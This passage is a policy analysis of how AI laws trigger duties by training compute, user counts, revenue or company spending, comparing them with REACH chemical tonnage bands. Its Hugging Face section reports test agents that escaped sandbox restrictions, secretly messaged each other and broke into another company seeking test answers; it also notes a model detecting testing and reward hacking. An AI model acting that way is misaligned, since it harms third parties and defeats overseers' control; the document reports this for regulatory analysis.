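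Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The Commission can also learn from outsiders. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes new channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking compute, since a large training run needs many staff and some of them will know its size.

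In the same article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the break-in in July 2026. If the Commission can miss an incident like that, it could easily miss an understated compute figure, because there would be no victim to report it.

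There seems to be no public record of a developer understating its compute to avoid a legal duty. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, California doesn't collect the figures, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Nobody has systematically checked developers' compute figures against their records, as inspectors did for tonnage in 2019.

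Three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what AI providers declare about themselves, including their compute figures. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about recent safety incidents, their security and how hard their new models are to monitor. The newsletter's account of those questions does not mention training compute.

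## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it tend to be more dangerous than the models below it. This requires that more training compute makes models more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Most of the arguments for and against these thresholds date from 2024. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that compute is still a good way to separate small models from large ones, but a poor way to rank the most advanced models, which matter most to legislators.

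### The case for compute as a first filter

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as

$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

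A model's abilities change less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. But a cyber-attack also either works or fails, so the jumps can still matter to a regulator. Training compute can therefore be a reason to examine a model even if it doesn't predict the results.

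*Training Compute Thresholds* adds that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods normally gets a worse model. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small firms and universities.

Both works propose using compute only as a filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold, and regulators would decide on restrictions after seeing the results. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that without a filter, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that almost certainly aren't dangerous, and that start-ups would be least able to afford this. This is a good argument for having some filter, but the case for using compute as that filter also depended on the premise that the most advanced language models had consistently been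 those trained with the most compute.

### The case against

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Cohere develops and sells language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

Cohere argues that cleaner data, better model designs and improvements after the main training run can raise a model's capability with little or no extra compute. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion.

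Cohere's example is weaker than it looks because it compares the models by size, while a compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The standard estimate gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon is 22 times as large but took only about five times the compute. Still, Meta made up for that fivefold difference in compute within about seven months of Falcon's release.

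Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, but in the same month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Cohere's other main objection has held up better. The company argued that even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety training and how people use the model.

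Supporters and critics of compute thresholds can both be right about capability, because how strongly it correlates with training compute depends on which models one compares. The earlier formula for volume and exposure also applies here, with compute replacing volume and a developer's efficiency at turning compute into capability replacing the fraction of a chemical that reaches people.

Suppose that developers typically differ from the average in efficiency by a factor of about three. Compute then explains about 92% of the variation in capability among models spread evenly between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, but only 25% among models between 10^25 and 10^26. The factor of three is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Compute is good enough to distinguish a student project from a leading model, but it is a poor way to rank the leading models. This matters little for a threshold set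 well below the leading models, but a threshold set among them will misclassify many.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Kaplan is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, similarly attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms.

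机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, adds Kaplan's prediction that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, one of the largest, and guessed that methods developed since then could produce an equally capable model with a third of that compute. According to the same discussion, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving out later stages of training.

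Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note Willison (2025) posted in March. Later models may well have been bigger, but most of the 2026 models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's total use of compute has grown rapidly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip achieves 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run using 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Anthropic's spending in that quarter would have paid for about 70 such runs.

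The rest of the money goes largely on serving customers and on research, including experiments and synthetic data. This also helps explain why developers have not trained much larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. Such a run could have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to answer users and run experiments.

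So compute still matters a great deal, but one training run is a poor measure of how much of it a company has used to improve its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, a company that doubles its research compute makes progress about 37% faster with the same staff. None of that compute has to go into the final training run, so a model's legal total may exclude much of it.

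Compute thresholds may remain somewhat useful against small newcomers, because many algorithmic improvements work better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique saves hardly any compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25, so a small company that learned the technique would gain little from it.

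### What laws set at 10^26 can miss

California, New York and South Korea all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A single training run above that amount brings a company under California's SB 53, according to the National Law Review.

But the main duties apply only to the company's models above 10^26 FLOP. If a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a better one a year later with 8 × 10^25, it must report on the first but not the second. If Kaplan's prediction is right, a new company could reach the frontier without legally becoming a frontier developer.

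McCandlish, also a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion on the day of the disclosure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. It is unclear how he knew this, because OpenAI's models carried out the break-in and he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures.

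Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold that would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). It says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, although his claim also makes Anthropic look efficient.

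The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25, so it will cover many models that the other laws miss. The number is uncertain because Anthropic says it used considerably less than 10^26 in many cases but does not give exact figures.

### Reinforcement learning

In 2024 *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share the paper reported for a large model was about 14%. But it cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a small amount of extra compute could already make a large difference.

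Kaplan's article shows how large the difference can be. It reports several models' loss after pre-training and their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
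| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's model losses are not comparable because the companies measure them on different text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the capability scores also come from different test settings. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher, mainly because OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning to reason through problems.

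GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for supporters of compute thresholds. OpenAI called the model its largest when releasing it in February 2025. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better pre-training loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The 2024 premise that the most advanced model is the one with the most compute therefore probably stopped being true within months.

The EU and California count reinforcement learning compute, which is better than leaving it out. But they give an operation that teaches a model to reason the same weight as one that makes it slightly better at predicting web pages, so total compute is still an imperfect measure of capability and risk.

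Loss would be a worse basis for a legal threshold than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. In response, Kaplan objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for instance by changing how fast the model learns near the end of pre-training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would do the company little harm. To get under a compute threshold, a company has to miscount its operations or use fewer of them, which usually puts it at some disadvantage.

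### From capability to risk

The second link, between capability and danger, has had less study. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it acts against its developer's wishes. But it may act that way less often. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and then ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. A lower score is better:

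| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model, Fable 5.2, behaved best. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior. Four models from one company can't establish a general rule either.

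If the pattern is real, though, models trained with more compute can do more harm each time they misbehave, but they misbehave less often. The risk of deliberate misuse has no such offset unless the models also get better at refusing harmful requests.

Kaplan concludes that if regulators or companies restricted only pre-training, developers would probably train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its users want. A threshold that counts all training compute gives developers less reason to shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

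### Distillation

The law firm Cravath (2026) points out that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the training compute.

For example, a company might have a model with 500 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It could use that model to write a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, and then train a new model with 30 billion parameters on the text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^23. Under the EU's rules, the new model's total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the company doesn't publish the text. That is about an eighth of the threshold for systemic risk and about 1% of the compute used to train the first, stronger model.

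The small model will usually be less capable than its teacher, so the product that avoids the law is usually less dangerous too. But it may keep much of the teacher's ability in one field, and if that field is cyber-attacks, its low compute total understates the risk.

### Compute used after training

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. With more of it, the model can reason for longer or try the same problem many times. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a success, just as testing more rats raises the chance of seeing a harmful effect. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. This works best when the user can easily recognise a success, as an attacker can when a piece of code opens a locked system. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that extra inference might let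 a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. That factor of 100 would be enough for a model well below the EU threshold to match the ability of one at the California threshold.

None of the regimes that Ansari examined in September 2026 attaches duties to inference. He lists 20 ways governments could monitor or control inference, and judges that 15 of them could build on technology already in commercial use. But they mostly depend on companies cooperating, and he rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

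A model's total inference compute grows with use, so counting it would measure something quite different from capability. The 200-billion-parameter model in the counting example took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. If 100 million people each ask for ten such answers a day, inference compute exceeds training compute in about four weeks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for widely used systems, total inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

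The total compute used to run a model is the closest thing in AI to tonnage, because it rises with the number of users and how much they use it. Compute per answer is, like training compute, a proxy for hazard, because it changes what the model can achieve in one attempt.

The distinction is becoming more important as companies run more AI agents, which work on long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A law based only on training compute would not account for any of that growth.

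### How the EU can correct the number

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions with a developed procedure for correcting mistakes in both directions. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has these capabilities.

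The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters and the amount and quality of training data
- training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- what kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in tests, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
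- how many businesses and other registered users it has in the EU.

If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk and the provider must meet the full set of duties. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

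These procedures resemble the hazard and use overrides in REACH, with some important differences:

| AI Act | Closest equivalent in REACH | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Substance evaluation | Designation brings the full set of duties for systemic risk, while ECHA has to justify each study it requests |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Member states' proposals of substances to evaluate | The panel consists of independent experts, not authorities |
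| Rebuttal by the provider | Exemptions in the second column and Annex XI | The Commission has to accept a rebuttal, while an exemption stands unless ECHA objects |

The rule on rebuttals avoids a weakness in REACH, where ECHA may never look at a claimed exemption.

Designation can also miss dangerous models, because the test compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models. A small model that is excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at everything else would probably not qualify, and might not count as general-purpose at all. Under REACH, ECHA can ask for more studies on a suspected poison without showing that it is among the most toxic substances on the market.

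The Commission needs evidence before it can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but the provider of such a model has no duty under the Act to test for dangerous capabilities. Annex III of REACH has the same problem with low-volume substances. The problem should be easier to overcome in AI, at least for models on public sale. An outside researcher can start testing such a model within minutes, whereas a study of repeated exposure in rats takes months and a specialised laboratory. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

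REACH starts from exposure, and its overrides mostly add information about hazard. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mostly adds better information about hazard to a system that already starts from hazard, though its criteria on users also bring in exposure. Officials in California and New York have no comparable power to designate a model, so one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside the frontier-model rules however capable or popular it is.

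Companies and authorities have used REACH's overrides for years and fought over them in many appeals. It is unclear whether anyone has yet used the AI Act's procedures. A designation should become visible, because the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A successful rebuttal would be harder to notice, since the model would be missing from the list, like one that had never reached the threshold. The Commission has also had little time to build a case for designation, since its enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

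## Triggers based on market reach and triggers based on development

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years later nearly all the model's users have moved to newer models. Its training compute hasn't changed, so the AI Act still presumes that it has systemic risk. Under REACH, a company that imports a solvent and loses nearly all its customers would drop to a lower tonnage band and have to provide fewer studies.

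That seems to favour counting sales or users, but nobody can count users until the product is released, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists. A chemical company can forecast next year's tonnage fairly well, since its output can't grow much faster than its factories. But an app can gain tens of millions of users in a few months, and its developer may not predict that growth.

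Because tonnage can fall, REACH gives companies an incentive to reduce exposure, but it also leads to disputes over tonnage downgrades. An AI developer can't shed the duties attached to a little-used model without withdrawing it.

The developer alone decides how much compute to use, while user numbers depend partly on the public. But a developer can also limit sign-ups, much as an importer can stop at 99 tonnes, so companies can stay below either kind of threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision", meaning conduct somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, in discussing how companies might respond to the AI Act.

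Tonnage is also a proxy for exposure, and training compute for capability. Like tonnage, a user count indicates exposure. It measures how many people a fault could reach, but not how severe the fault could be.

### User and revenue tests already in law

The AI Act's criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk include its market reach. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. This doesn't automatically put the model in the systemic-risk category, because the Commission weighs reach together with the other criteria.

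The threshold is based on the number of businesses that use a model, not the number of people they serve. A model that one phone maker builds into 50 million phones has one business user, while a model that 10,000 hairdressers use to write appointment reminders meets the threshold. The Act also lists the number of registered end-users as a criterion, but sets no figure for it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, comes closer to a tonnage threshold. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess their services' risks every year and pay for independent audits. The law covers services, not AI models, so a chatbot's number of users matters only if the chatbot counts as a platform or search engine.

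The published user count lags behind a service's growth because it is a six-month average, and the heavier duties start four months after the Commission tells a company that it has designated the service. If a service doubled its users every month, it would have about 137 million in the latest month by the time its six-month average reached the threshold of 45 million. The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million for a full year. A similar rule in REACH would have discouraged companies from moving to a lower tonnage band until ECHA closed the file and then increasing their volume again.

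California's SB 53 places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company that earns billions from advertising exceeds the threshold before it has sold access to any model. A start-up may fall below it even if it gives a powerful model to 100 million people for free. The threshold makes more sense as a measure of what a company can afford, and affordability was also one of the reasons for the one-tonne limit in REACH.

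### Three difficult cases

**A small model with many users.** Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and it attracts 60 million users who each have 30 conversations a month. If it gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, that would happen 1,800 times a month, compared with about once every six months if it had 6,000 users.

California imposes no frontier-model duties for this chatbot. In the EU, its developer has to document the model but doesn't have to look for systemic risks unless the Commission designates it. Designation would fit the Act poorly, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and this model is unusual only in its popularity. A threshold based on the number of users would easily cover it.

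A threshold based on user numbers would miss a powerful model that only its developer uses, since such a model might have a few hundred users, all of them staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* mentions that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that early in 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

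A compute threshold can cover such a model if the law applies before release. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU's position is less clear. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights.

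*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out an argument that the Act could cover most use of a model inside the company that developed it. To be useful there, a model normally needs tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. The Act's preamble treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The argument depends on "service" including service to the developer's own staff. Against it, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The paper leaves the question open.

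Freshfields, another law firm, explains that uploading a model to a public repository is enough to place it on the EU market, even if the model is free. The research exemption can therefore end when a model is uploaded. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models alongside their papers may be liable under the Act.

A developer that releases a model for download loses track of its users. Someone may download the model and never open it, or put it in an app with a million customers. People can also copy and modify it without returning to the original download page. REACH avoids this problem because it counts tonnes at the manufacturer or importer, and customers can't copy a chemical. The AI Act's criteria don't help much with downloaded models, because they count registered users and a download may not require registration.

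Compute works better here, at least for large models, because the developer knows the figure before publishing the model. But small downloadable models can do a lot of diffuse harm. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was examining concerns that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might be giving people access to tools for making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. Such tools need far less than 10^25 FLOP. The platform is probably the most practical place to count downloads or act on complaints.

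### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was also the victim of the clearest case so far of an AI model causing harm before anyone could buy it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they were capable of. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and the agents running on them were supposed to work separately.

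The agents got around both restrictions. They left each other messages, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where some of them were looking for solutions to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to do any of this. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these were. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot". Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had also hacked into three organisations during testing.

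No user threshold would have covered the research model, because it had no customers. A compute threshold could have applied before training began, if the model was large enough. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but that is not enough to tell whether training it took more than 10^26 FLOP.

REACH can safely leave most research alone because the quantity of a substance in a laboratory limits the damage an accident can do. A spill of 500 grams of solvent, for example, can't poison a city. An AI model has no such limit, because it is as capable in the laboratory as it would be on sale, and it may have fewer safeguards during testing.

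### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

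The Commission may see it differently. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duty to assess risks begins with pre-training, which gives this view some support. But that reasoning works best for a model intended for the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exemption for them if that model was already on sale in the EU.

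Two other ways around the exemption look weaker. One is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

The other route relies on REACH, which defines scientific research as taking place under "controlled conditions". According to ECHA's guidance, this means having measures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* suggests using this idea to interpret the AI Act. An experiment whose agents break into another company is plainly not under control. But the suggestion concerns Article 2(6), a separate exemption for models made solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) has no such condition.

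Küsters's reading seems to fit the text better. He suggests that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, for example in the code of practice or in guidance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so a clarification there could work for them. The code couldn't bind a company that refused to sign, and if the Act does exempt such tests, only legislators can change that.

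The Commission has pressed ahead anyway. Its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, including about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

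### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, propose a trigger based on characteristics of the company rather than on its users or a particular model. As an example, they would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for everything it does at the frontier, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff.

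Part of their case is that "a model" is a poor legal unit. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new". If a model keeps learning after release, lawmakers also have to decide whether the computation used to run it counts as training. A company regulated as a whole could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models, and report major decisions in between.

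AI has also been compared with medicines and banks. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Chemicals are more like medicines, while a frontier AI developer is more like a bank, since the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring and security.

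The Hugging Face break-in a year later fits this argument well. The model's abilities were only part of the cause. Agents shared infrastructure that was supposed to keep them apart, and a warning from May didn't reach the people who needed it in July. Company-wide rules could cover those failures even if the model was below every compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a company could split its spending between subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. REACH has no such rule, so five subsidiaries with 90 tonnes each all stay below the 100-tonne threshold. SB 53 avoids this problem in its revenue test by including affiliates.

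They find the other objection more worrying. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, many of the companies building those models will spend far less than $1 billion. They concede that they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They suggest a separate regime if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if it isn't.

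Spending as a trigger also has some of the weaknesses of compute. A company has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and prices and methods change. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so it might not have passed a $1 billion test that year even though it was already a leading developer. A company-wide spending trigger would also miss the popular chatbot that gives bad medical advice if its developer spends little.

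Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could mix the two approaches, for example by imposing company-wide duties on any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. This would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute, but they consider it a sensible intermediate step.

### Which trigger suits which harm

Diffuse harm, such as bad advice or emotional dependence, grows roughly in proportion to use, and much of the evidence about it can come only from real users. A user threshold therefore suits this kind of harm. The duty to study it can reasonably begin when there are enough users and end when they leave.

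Severe harm from misuse also becomes more likely as more people get access to a model, but a user threshold would come too late. Suppose that one user in ten million is willing and able to cause a disaster with it. If *n* people have used the model, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^n$$

That is about 10% with a million users and 99% with 45 million. The one-in-ten-million figure is invented, but for any harm that a single user can cause, the developer has to produce the evidence before release. If the model can cause the harm by itself, as in July, the developer has to produce the evidence before running the model with access to anything important. Only a trigger based on development comes early enough.

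A law could use both triggers and attach different duties to each. If *C* is the model's training compute, *S* the company's yearly spending on AI research and development, and *U* the number of users, then

$$\text{Duty} = \underbrace{D_{\text{severe}}}_{\text{if } C \ge c \text{ or } S \ge s} \;\cup\; \underbrace{D_{\text{diffuse}}}_{\text{if } U \ge u}$$

Here *c*, *s* and *u* are the thresholds. *D*<sub>severe</sub> would include secure testing, evaluations for dangerous abilities and incident reports, and it would apply whether or not the company planned to sell the model. *D*<sub>diffuse</sub> would consist of studies of how the model affects its users.

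| Model | Duties for severe harm | Duties for diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot with 60 million users | Only if its developer is a big spender or a regulator designates it | Yes, until its users leave |
| Powerful model used only by its developer | Yes, before internal use | No |
| Powerful model that anyone can download | Yes, before the upload | Yes, with wide use presumed |
| Small model that anyone can download | Usually not | Only if there is evidence of wide use |
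| The research model in the July break-in | Yes, at least because of OpenAI's spending | No |

A rule that applies when either trigger is met can cover developers that a rule requiring both would miss. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a start-up with little revenue is exempt from them however powerful its model is. The exemption may be justified by what the start-up can afford, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

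A regulator could presume that powerful downloadable models are widely used, as REACH assumes the highest amount when a mixture's content is uncertain. Applying this presumption to every uploaded model would create too much paperwork for students and hobbyists, so it should probably apply only to models above the compute threshold. For models below the threshold, the regulator would have to rely on download counts and complaints, and would miss models that spread by private copying.

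## Fixed tonnage bands and adjustable compute thresholds

An importer of 100 tonnes of solvent a year must provide the Annex IX studies now, as it would have in REACH's first years, and a tonne of the solvent is just as toxic. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, because developers have learned to use computation better. It therefore makes sense that the legislators fixed the tonnages in REACH itself but let the Commission change the compute threshold in the AI Act. So far, neither the tonnages nor the compute threshold has changed.

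### Who can change REACH's thresholds

REACH sets the one-tonne limit in Article 6, the four bands in Article 12, and the 10-tonne threshold for a chemical safety assessment in Article 14. To change any of them, the Commission has to propose an amendment and the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on it, which usually takes years.

The annexes, which list the studies, are easier to change. The Commission can amend them through comitology, in which a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft. The European Parliament and the Council can veto the draft but can't rewrite it, so the National Law Review slightly overstates the case when it describes this as happening without the Parliament's involvement.

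The Commission can therefore change the requirements for a band without changing its tonnage limits. If it moved the 28-day study from Annex VIII to Annex VII, the threshold for that study would fall from 10 tonnes to 1. It can't change the threshold for the chemical safety assessment this way, because that threshold is in an article rather than an annex.

### The reviews of duties at 1 to 10 tonnes

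The legislators knew in 2006 that they were requiring little safety evidence in the lowest tonnage band, and in Article 138(1) they told the Commission to consider whether companies should carry out chemical safety assessments below 10 tonnes too. The deadline was 1 June 2014 for substances known or presumed to cause cancer, inheritable mutations or reproductive harm ("CMR substances"), and 1 June 2019 for all others. After weighing costs and benefits, the Commission "may, if appropriate" propose a change.

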